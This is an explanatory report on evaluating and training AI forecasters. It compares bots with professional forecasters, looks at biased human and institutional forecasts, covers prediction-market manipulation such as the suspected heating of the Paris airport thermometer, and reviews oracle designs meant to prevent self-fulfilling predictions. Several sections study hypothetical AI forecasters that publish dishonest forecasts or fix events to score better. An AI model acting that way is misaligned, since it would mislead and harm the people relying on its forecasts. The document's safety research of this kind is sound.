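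*Consistency checks* compare a model's answers to related questions and don't require known outcomes. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, its total Brier loss on the two questions will be 0.52 whether or not the event happens. Answering 50% to both would give 0.50, so the tester already knows that the forecasts could be better. Lee and colleagues describe a dataset with ten consistency rules, including that a reworded question should get the same answer and that an event cannot be more likely than something it implies. They also report that the winner of a Metaculus bot tournament improved its forecasts by asking about related possibilities, such as whether GDP would fall in seasons other than the one in question.

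A forecaster can pass these checks without being accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies all three rules mentioned here, so training a model only to be consistent could make it useless.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus's FutureEval series compares bots with professional forecasters on live questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots entered, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the ten best bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

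| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On yes/no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. For that season, Metaculus calculated a 0.001% chance of a gap this large if the two teams were equally good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time (two-sided p = 0.935).

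The p-value implies the confidence interval in the last row of the table. Within that interval, either team could be up to about six points better, so the result does not prove that the teams are equal. The interval is wide because there were few questions and spring scores varied greatly from one question to the next. With that much variation, Metaculus would have needed about 850 shared questions for a gap of 1.25 points to reach twice its standard error.

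The result also depends on which bots are in the team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so only the best bots were close to the professionals. Choosing the ten best by their results on the shared questions would have overstated their skill, because some would have been lucky. Metaculus avoids this by choosing the team based on results from questions that the professionals don't answer. When it ranked all forecasters individually, professionals took the top four places in summer 2026 and the top nine in spring.

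Humans and AI systems compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty questions. An AI from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. De Neufville (2026), who has worked with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places partway through the summer cup. These placings are weak evidence about who is best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* stresses how much luck affects such contests, and in Aldous's simulations the best forecasters rarely won even with 100 questions.

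### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. As with FutureEval, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

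The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered the questions once. The AI systems answered newer questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the old baseline is sound. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

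Good Judgment also asks whether the models are just copying the market, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. It found that 442 were significantly worse and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entrants, because the price they saw was ten days older and less accurate. But 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard also scored no better than copying that older price would have.

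Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to beating the market, each with a Brier loss about 0.02 lower than the market's. Dominus estimates that about two of the 90 or so entries close to the market price would appear to beat it by luck even if none had a real advantage. Dominus still takes these two seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

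Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool.

### Conditional and long-range questions

These tests use questions that resolve fairly soon, but people often want forecasts that nobody can score in time, or at all. A conditional question might ask how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, nobody will learn whether the forecast was good. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at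 such questions, and were working on a benchmark to measure the difference.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. A bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A crash would then be more likely if they won, even if their win did nothing to cause it. One approach is to ask for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who won. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

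The institute plans to study causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which gives them the true answer to a causal question. Experiments in the game cannot show whether a model that does well there would do equally well in the real world.

Long-range questions resolve too late for anyone to use the scores to choose a model. Backtests don't help much, because they can use only events between a model's cutoff and the present. Paleka and colleagues note that this period is getting shorter, and that success at short-range forecasting may not carry over to longer ranges.

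Forecasting skill may not have carried over to AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. A single surprise is weak evidence, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts disagree that there is a problem.

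Testers can still check forecasts on such questions for consistency. For example, a model should not give an event a higher chance of happening by 2040 than by 2050. Testers can also compare an early forecast with a later one. Lee and colleagues suggest training on later market prices when a question has not resolved, and a tester could likewise score a forecast for 2040 against next year's price. A model trained this way would learn to repeat the market's errors, as it would if trained on current prices. Some training designs instead build long-range forecasts from short steps that can each be scored.

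## Records of people, agencies and markets rewarded for forecasts

Governments forecast their own budgets, and an optimistic forecast helps them long before anyone can check it. A finance minister who expects strong growth can present a budget that seems to balance without higher taxes or spending cuts. In 2001 the White House claimed that US budget surpluses would total nearly $5 trillion over the next ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

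*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts with results in 33 countries, 26 of them European, to look for a pattern in such errors. In the table, a positive number means the forecasts were too optimistic on average.

| Years ahead | Error in the budget balance (% of GDP) | Error in economic growth (percentage points) |
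|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

These errors grew in one direction at longer range, whereas an honest forecaster's errors would also grow but should roughly cancel out over enough years. The two columns are connected, because a budget typically worsened by about half a point of GDP for each point by which growth fell short. By that ratio, optimism about growth accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points at three years.

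Individual countries differed widely from these averages. US and British forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of the two countries' actual deficits. Their governments kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear, but it did not. Forecasts in South Africa, Canada and New Zealand were too pessimistic on average.

### Budget forecasts under a deficit limit

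Euro members have an extra reason to make optimistic forecasts. The Stability and Growth Pact limits their deficits to 3% of GDP, and a government above the limit can use a forecast of faster growth to promise a return below it. The economists Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts called this "planning to cheat".

Frankel found that budget forecasts made two years ahead were too optimistic by about 1.5% of GDP in countries under the pact, compared with 0.5% in other countries. The gap was smaller for forecasts one and three years ahead, where it could have been due to chance. The pact's members were most optimistic in booms. Their two-year error grew by about half a percent of GDP for each percentage point that output was above trend. Once Frankel allowed for this, the remaining gap was no longer significant. Frankel concludes that the pact makes the bias worse mainly in booms, which officials assume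 will last.

The calculation behind that conclusion allows errors to rise in booms only for the pact's members, so it doesn't directly test whether they did worse than other countries. For all 33 countries together, the two-year error rose by about a quarter of a percent of GDP per point of boom. This suggests that the effect was weaker outside the pact, but Frankel doesn't report a test of the difference.

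Hindsight may also make the effect of booms look larger than it is. Economists usually fit a trend to the whole period, including years after the forecasts were made. A year then looks like a boom partly because growth was weak afterwards, and even an unbiased forecaster in that year would have overestimated the growth to come. For many of the European countries, the three-year comparison covers only 2001 to 2009, which ends in a global recession that few people expected.

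Some of the optimism may not be dishonest. A government can publish the budget it is aiming for, and political pressure may then push spending above it. Officials may expect this and still prefer an ambitious target to an accurate forecast. The countries in the pact also differ from the others in many ways. Italy and other Mediterranean members had to work hardest to meet the euro's entry conditions, and several earlier studies found the largest biases there. But Britain, which never sought to join, had one of the largest biases in Frankel's data.

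The best evidence for the incentive explanation is that the errors changed when the reward did. In the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts were not. Frankel interprets this to mean that governments gained nothing by exaggerating their budget forecasts, because admission depended on actual budget results, or at least on the results they published. Once countries were members, they could often rely on a forecast instead of actual results. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries with deficits above 3% kept forecasting future deficits below 3% every year until the crisis of 2010.

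Canada's government underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. From 1994 to 2004, under a stricter commitment to a balanced budget, it overestimated them, perhaps to leave a margin for bad news. Governments have a reason to forecast cautiously when missing a target would embarrass them, and optimistically when they need only a plausible plan.

Chile tried to remove the temptation. Since 2000 it has allowed larger deficits only when output or the price of copper, its main export, is below its long-run trend. Two panels of outside experts estimate these trends each year, so ministers can't justify a deficit by claiming that a trend is higher. Chile saved much of the money from the copper boom of 2003 to 2008 and spent it in the recession that followed.

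Frankel credits the panels for Chile's lack of optimism. Its one-year-ahead forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels began only in 2000, so some of Chile's caution may predate them. Independent forecasters can also receive misleading instructions. The US Congressional Budget Office has to assume that a tax cut will end on the date written into the law, so politicians have passed temporary cuts that they openly planned to extend.

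### Rain forecasts that lean towards rain

The Weather Channel, a US broadcaster with a popular website, seems to have the same incentive to exaggerate the chance of rain as the weather presenter in the opening section. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 of the website's forecasts with hourly records from nearby weather stations. They collected the forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months from November 2004.

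The same-day forecasts gave an average rain chance of 23%, but it rained only 18% of the time. Most of the error was in the low forecasts. The site gave a 20% chance on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

Forecasting 20% when the chance is 5.5% adds 0.145² = 0.021 to the expected Brier loss, which would otherwise be 0.052. The bias is more surprising because the Weather Channel used the highest chance of rain for any single hour of a 12-hour period. The chance of rain at some point in those 12 hours must be at least that high, so this definition should have made the forecasts too low.

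Bickel and Kim blame the company's software. Its meteorologists edited descriptions, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering probabilities. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted any chance of precipitation up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly the same.

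Another technical flaw in the site's forecasts is easy to mistake for a deliberate choice. Eight days ahead, the site gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Its meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so the gap came from the automatic system, not from the company avoiding 50% because it sounds indecisive. The eight-day forecasts also overstated the chance of rain by about 5 percentage points, as much as the same-day ones did, while the seven-day forecasts slightly understated it.

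The bias is well established, but its cause is uncertain. Bickel and Kim did not test whether the company gained from the bias. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim later attributed the results to the company's "forecasting policies and tools", and a company can choose its policies to please viewers. A direct test would compare the probabilities the company's meteorologists believed with those it published.

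### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Budget officials and broadcasters can only bend a forecast. A bettor with access to the measuring instrument may be able to change the result. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris suddenly jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set the highest temperature of the day at the site, and Polymarket used that figure to settle bets on the weather in Paris. (Euronews (2026) dates the second jump to 19 April.)

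One anonymous trader bet $119 that the temperature on 15 April would pass about 18°C, and made a $21,398 profit. If the trader held the bet until it settled, the price implied a chance of about 0.6%. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size, and that the trader deleted the account after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the jump in temperature.

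The readings, the bet and the payout are established, as is the complaint that Météo-France, the national weather service, made to the airport police about interference with its equipment. The claim that somebody heated the sensor to win a bet is still a suspicion, though a reasonable one. A winning long shot is weak evidence by itself, because any unlikely result pays whoever happened to bet on it. The unusual size of the bet and the normal readings at nearby stations are harder to explain by luck. Users of online forums guessed that the sensor was heated with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

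The investigation was open in late April, when *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reported that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. In mid-May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still wrote that the tampering had "allegedly" happened. Separately, the French gambling regulator, the ANJ, ordered internet providers on 16 July to block Polymarket over the promotion of illegal gambling, as described in its *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). The regulator had been looking into the site since November 2024. Polymarket announced in August that it was challenging the block in court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026), but that case will not determine whether anyone heated the thermometer.

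### Resolution sources and settlement windows

The Paris bets depended on a single reading from one instrument. A daily maximum is especially easy to manipulate because one brief spike can set it and later readings can't lower it. Warming a sensor by 5°C for ten minutes on a mild evening might raise the day's maximum by several degrees, but it would raise the 24-hour average by only 5 × 10/1,440, or about 0.03°C.

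Using several instruments also makes tampering harder. If a bet settles on the middle reading of three thermometers at different sites, heating one can't push the result above the higher of the other two, so a cheat would have to tamper with two sites at once to push it higher. Polymarket instead switched to another single sensor, at the smaller Le Bourget airport. Its bets no longer depend on a sensor that somebody may have tampered with, but a cheat could try the same thing at the new one.

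Organisers also need a rule for readings that look wrong. Euronews reports that Polymarket neither cancelled the Paris contracts nor refunded the bets, although it had paused the settlement of other disputed markets. Final settlements spare traders long arguments over who won, but also let a cheat keep the money. An organiser could delay paying out by a day or two to compare the reading with those from neighbouring stations.

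Kalshi, one of Polymarket's main rivals, announced in August 2026 that it would settle some weather markets on data from The Weather Company, which runs the Weather Channel's app and website. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, writes that humans have very little control over the weather and presents these markets as much harder for insiders to exploit. But a cheat needs to control only the measurement, as the Paris case shows. A professional data company may be better at spotting a faulty sensor, but its staff could become insiders if they see or correct the figures before they are published. Kalshi's weather trading is growing and is on course for $1.1 billion a year.

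Bets on prices have the same weakness. Suppose a contract pays out if Bitcoin is above $100,000 at noon, and just before noon the price is $99,990. A trader with a large bet on "yes" could buy enough Bitcoin to push the price up by $20 for one second and win the bet. If the contract settles on the average price over the last minute, the same push adds only 33 cents to the average. To win, the trader would have to keep the price $20 higher for more than half the minute while others sold at the inflated price.

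Carter (2026) reports in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that Polymarket adopted a time-weighted average of this kind for seven cryptocurrencies in August 2026. Averaging makes manipulation more expensive, but if the price is within a few cents of the threshold, a small push held for a minute is still enough to change the outcome. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the trader can win compared with the cost of moving the price. Limiting bet sizes would therefore also help, especially on thinly traded assets.

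### Bettors who control the event

ANJ's *Prediction market platforms* warns that when bettors can influence the event they bet on, the market gives them a financial reason to bring about bad outcomes, such as sabotage in sport or violence in a conflict.

If a market gives an election candidate a 40% chance of winning, a contract that pays $1 if the candidate loses costs about 60 cents. The candidate could buy 10,000 of these contracts for $6,000, withdraw from the race and collect $10,000. Betting on a win would give the candidate another reason to campaign, but in a small market it could also push up the displayed chance of winning, which donors might take as a sign of real support. The price would then be a performative forecast, published by someone who gains from its effect.

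It is easy to write a ban on betting by candidates, but harder to write one that covers everyone with similar power, including campaign staff, relatives and friends who bet on a candidate's behalf. Anonymous accounts make such a ban even harder to enforce, as the Paris case shows.

Some insiders know the outcome but do not affect it. Michigan Public mentions a trader suspected of using inside information to make more than $500,000 on bets that included the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Other traders have stood outside the Super Bowl stadium to time the national anthem, or searched the code of a musician's website for unannounced records. Trading on such information is unfair to the other traders, but it makes the market's forecast more accurate. An organiser who wants only good forecasts might therefore tolerate informed insiders, but would still have to exclude people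 who can affect the outcome or its measurement.

### Predictions that change people's choices

A prediction can also change behaviour when nobody has a financial interest in it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from philosophy. In the main version, participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The researchers told participants that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted.

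Taking both boxes earns $1 more than taking only box B, whatever box B contains. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only box B tend to find $3 in it. The AI did not actually predict anyone's choice. In the first study, for example, the researchers programmed it to give everyone the same prediction.

| Study | What participants were told | Share who took only box B, or the equivalent |
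|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random wheel filled box B | 26.0% |
| 1 | An AI predicted their choice | 41.0% |
| 2 | A random generator filled box B | 15.3% |
| 2 | An AI predicted their choice | 45.0% |
| 2 | An AI predicted their choice after chatting with them | 42.0% |
| 3 | No prediction (imagined everyday situations) | 10.6% |
| 3 | An AI's prediction (imagined everyday situations) | 26.7% |
| 3 | A human expert's prediction (imagined everyday situations) | 36.6% |

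In the first two studies combined, the odds of giving up the extra dollar were 3.39 times higher with an AI than with a random device. The third study suggests the effect isn't specific to AI, since it was somewhat larger with a human expert.

Naito and Shirado argue that giving up the dollar can be rational for people who treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability a, someone who reasons this way expects 3a dollars from box B alone and 4 − 3a from both boxes, so taking only box B is better when a is above two thirds. Participants in the second study thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box held similar beliefs to those who took both. Even this reasoning therefore favoured taking both boxes for the average participant.

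In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. For about half, the AI always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted two. In the second group, the share taking only box B fell over the five rounds but was still 30.6% in the last. Naito and Shirado compare this with the 15.3% who took only box B with a random generator in the second study, and conclude that the AI's influence persisted through five failed predictions in a row.

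That conclusion is too strong. The prediction of "two boxes" failed only for people who took one box, so most participants in this group saw it succeed in the last round. Anyone for whom it failed five times must have taken one box every time. The study also compares people in their fifth round with different people who chose only once. The 30.6% figure is not clearly higher than the 26% who took one box in the first study's random group. A better test would have included a random device over five rounds.

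Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its predictions. The starting figure had to be close to 50% because the researchers had randomly assigned the two predictions to groups of nearly equal size. Accuracy then rose because people who always faced an empty box B learned to take both boxes, as the AI had predicted. In the other group, where box B always held $3, behaviour hardly changed.

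Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. It resembles the fixed points described earlier, except that participants did not see the prediction before they chose, so they were responding to the money that followed from it. A bank could make its predictions look better in the same way by charging higher interest to customers it predicts will default. An evaluator who saw only the rise from 50.7% to 59.2% might well conclude that the AI had learned something.

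### How far the human cases apply to trained models

The experiment applies directly to AI forecasters, because the effect came from the participants and did not depend on anything the AI did. Any system that people believe can predict them might have a similar influence, however it was trained. The size of the effect outside a game with a few dollars at stake is unknown.

Budget forecasts can be too optimistic without anyone lying, which makes them a closer parallel to forecasting models than they may seem. Suppose three analysts make honest growth forecasts with independent errors of about one percentage point, and a minister always publishes the highest. The published forecasts will be too optimistic by about 0.85 points on average. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model users like best could introduce a bias in the same way. Bias can also have a technical cause, as it did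 in the Weather Channel's software and when GRPO's rescaling made models overconfident.

The Paris case applies less directly to models. Whoever heated the sensor, if anyone did, presumably understood the bet, had a plan and could reach the airport. To behave like this, a model would need some way to act on the world, and it would need to have either learned from live outcomes instead of past events or picked up a general habit of pursuing high scores. We also can't estimate from the human cases how often such behaviour would occur. People noticed the Paris readings because they were so strange, and a more careful cheat might have gone unnoticed.

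The form of the reward affects which events a forecaster would be tempted to fix. A market pays most for long shots, and the Paris trader made about 180 times the stake on an outcome the market priced as almost impossible. An AI that trades for profit would have the same incentive. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who honestly gave that outcome a 0.6% chance would expect a loss of only about 0.006, so it would gain almost nothing by fixing the result. It would gain most, up to 0.25, by fixing events with an even chance. An example is whether tomorrow's highest temperature will round up to 19°C or down to 18°C, which someone might be able to decide by warming the thermometer by a tenth of a degree.

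## Training designs that separate forecasting from reward

A model that trains on past events has no chance to influence them, so it may seem that such training could never teach a forecaster to steer the world. Ordinary training algorithms don't directly reward influence on live questions either. In the earlier example, an event has a chance of f(q) = 0.36 + 0.4q after a forecast of q. As q rises, the expected Brier loss changes at the rate

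2(q − f(q)) + 0.4(1 − 2q)

The part before the plus sign comes from the forecast's accuracy, and the part after it comes from the forecast's effect on the event. An ordinary training step treats the outcome as fixed, so it uses only the accuracy part, which is zero at the honest forecast of 60%. The sum of both parts is zero at 80%, the dishonest forecast with the best expected score.

A model could still come to take its own influence into account through the four routes that Hudson lists: search inside the model, selection among models, poor generalisation and training without gradients. For example, a model might work out its expected score if it printed 60% and if it printed 80%, then print whichever scores better. That model accounts for its influence even though the training algorithm never did. Generalisation is a risk because "say what is likely" and "say whatever scores best" lead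 to the same forecasts on past events, so a model trained on those events could learn either rule.

Hudson did not test these routes, although simulations by Krueger and colleagues showed that selection had this effect in small models. Zero-sum scoring changes the reward, while other designs change which outcomes count towards it or take the choice of forecast away from the model.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

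*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose a newspaper asks it for the chance of a run on a bank this month. The oracle writes down an answer, and a random device erases it with a probability of, say, 1%.

If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits to find out whether there is a run, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and pays the score as the reward. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the editor see the answer. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

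0.01 × (expected score if nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0

A forecast of 90% might cause a run if people read it, but in those cases the reward is zero whatever happens. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads the forecast, so the forecast cannot affect the event and the usual proof that proper scores reward honesty applies. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the chance of a run in a month when nobody reads its forecast.

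That figure can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and once people see that forecast the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The error on unread forecasts fell to zero during training, but the error on published ones did not. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been accurate for the company in this example, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

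Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since it assumes nobody reads it and is therefore about a world its readers are not in. The objection is fair for a company planning its budget, but for a warning, the world where nobody reads the answer may be the right one to describe. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. If a central bank learns that a bank run has a 30% chance when nobody is warned, it can step in to reduce the risk, and it doesn't matter that the forecast turned out too high.

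Scoring is also rare. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. A 50% chance would speed up learning but erase half the answers. Much of the training could use past events, because nobody read the model's forecasts of those either, but developers would have to keep the outcomes from leaking to the model.

A more awkward problem is that the world may behave unusually when the forecast goes unread. If the newspaper prints a forecast every day, nervous readers may take a blank space as a bad sign. An oracle rewarded only on blank days should allow for this panic, so the newspaper would print figures that are too high on all the other days. The more people rely on the forecasts, the less a blank day resembles an ordinary day.

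*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* offers a variant that erases answers only in an imagined world the system uses for planning. Users never lose an answer, but the forecasts depend on how realistic that imagined world is.

Armstrong and O'Rourke set several other conditions. The automatic system must be able to settle the question when nobody has read the answer. For example, if the question is whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must test the treatment even after an erasure. Users must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then depend on how people react to the second one's. The reward must cover only one episode, and the oracle must have no way to tamper with the scoring.

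The other design limits an oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people through clever wording, but its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names the share it expects to rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the forecast come true.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Training can also use forecasts that people read, provided each update treats the resulting probability of the event as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a procedure that publishes a forecast, observes how often the event follows, makes that frequency the next forecast and repeats. Each update uses only the accuracy part of the loss, so the forecast keeps changing unless it reaches a fixed point, where it equals the frequency that follows its publication.

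Their bank-run example has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If many similar banks have readers who respond in the same way, the starting forecast determines where the procedure ends up.

| Starting forecast | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| 70% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 90% |

A model that starts just below 60% ends up publishing forecasts that keep most banks safe, while one that starts just above 60% ends up causing runs. Oesterheld and colleagues think this approach could be safer than training for the best score because nothing selects the fixed point to serve a goal, although an accidental bank run is as bad for depositors as an intended one.

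The procedure doesn't always converge. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect a jam, so that a forecast of q leads to a jam with probability 1 − q. Starting from 30%, the forecast alternates between 30% and 70% forever. Moving the forecast only part of the way each time would bring it to 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that prices in a model of a prediction market end up close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much.

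Holding the outcome fixed doesn't prevent the other routes to influence. Suppose the two stable fixed points were 20% and 95%. Developers train several models from different starting points and keep the one with the best live record. The models that settled at 95% would cause bank runs and have a Brier loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for those at 20%, so the developers would choose one that caused runs.

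### Answers that are sets

Heitzig tries to remove the choice between fixed points. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance of success becomes 10%, and the same is true of 80% and 90%. Whichever figure it picks, the oracle decides something about her future, and her question gives no basis for the choice. Heitzig therefore has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

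It isn't enough to require that the probability that follows the announcement lies somewhere in the set. The single value 10% meets that condition, the single value 90% does too, and so does the useless answer "anything from 0% to 100%". Heitzig's rule is stricter. If f(C) is the event's probability after the oracle announces the set C, then C must satisfy

C = {f(C′) for every C′ contained in C}

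The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities, and readers may narrow it down to any part and act on that part alone. The set must contain every probability the event could have as a result, and no others. One such part is the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so the set always contains the event's probability without a forecast. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it.

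The answer is simplest if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig assumes that a higher forecast never makes the event less likely, and that people never react more extremely to a range than to the individual figures in it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach from there. If these assumptions hold for the newspaper's readers, the oracle reports "10% to 40%" when the chance of a run without a forecast is 40%, and "70% to 90%" when it is 70%. Asking whether the bank will avoid a run gives equivalent intervals, whereas reversing the question in this way reversed the exponential score's preference.

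The designer still has to decide whether the set must include every fixed point. Heitzig worked through a version of the startup example in which the chance of success is 40% without a forecast and ambiguity unsettles the founder. The smallest set covered roughly 10% to 26%, plus a few isolated values up to 40%, and left out both optimistic fixed points. Requiring every fixed point gave a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder. Heitzig leaves open which version is better.

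Training such an oracle is also difficult, because it must learn to predict how people would respond to many sets it never announces, while an outcome follows only the set it does announce. The method doesn't prevent harm either, since a newspaper that prints "70% to 90%" may still help to start a run. Heitzig accepts this because people consult an oracle to act on its answers, and the method aims only to deny the oracle a choice it could use for its own ends.

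### Scientist AI: recording claims as claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most complete of these designs, Scientist AI. It consists of a *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, and a *scaffold*, ordinary code that controls which of the Predictor's answers are released. The paper gives requirements for such a system but not an implementation.

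A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate the goals, flattery and deceptions in it. Bengio and colleagues' design would therefore start by labelling almost everything people write in the training data as a claim by a particular source at a particular time. In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth never stops accelerating upwards. The training data would record only that the society said this, leaving open whether it is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

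The Predictor has to model why people made these claims, and one possible reason is that a claim is true. Training must therefore include the truth of each claim as a separate unknown. Users can later ask about the fact itself instead of what people would say about it.

The target for the Predictor's answers is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from starting with a prior belief and updating it on all the data. Suppose 80% of products of some type are safe. Companies with a safe product always say that it is safe, and 90% of companies with an unsafe one say so too. After a company says that its product is safe, the probability rises only to

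0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 82%

If the same statement comes from a laboratory that passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the probability that the product is safe rises from 80% to 97%. The Predictor can therefore use claims as evidence without assuming they are true.

Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a large body of text, so a neural network would have to approximate it. A second component, the *Explainer*, would propose relevant statements in plain language, such as the steps of an argument. The Predictor would estimate how likely each is to be true and use these estimates in its final answer, which would also let people inspect the reasoning behind that answer.

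A network might not keep facts and claims apart in subjects where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues expect that it would, because a single fact can explain many people's statements, but they treat this as an assumption to test. One test would compare the network's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

### Training that ignores consequences

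The paper's main safeguard against influence is *consequence-invariant training*. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not depend on what happens, or is expected to happen, because of the model's deployed answers. This rules out reinforcement learning towards outcomes in the world, and also choosing the version whose published forecasts later proved most accurate, which is the selection route on Hudson's list.

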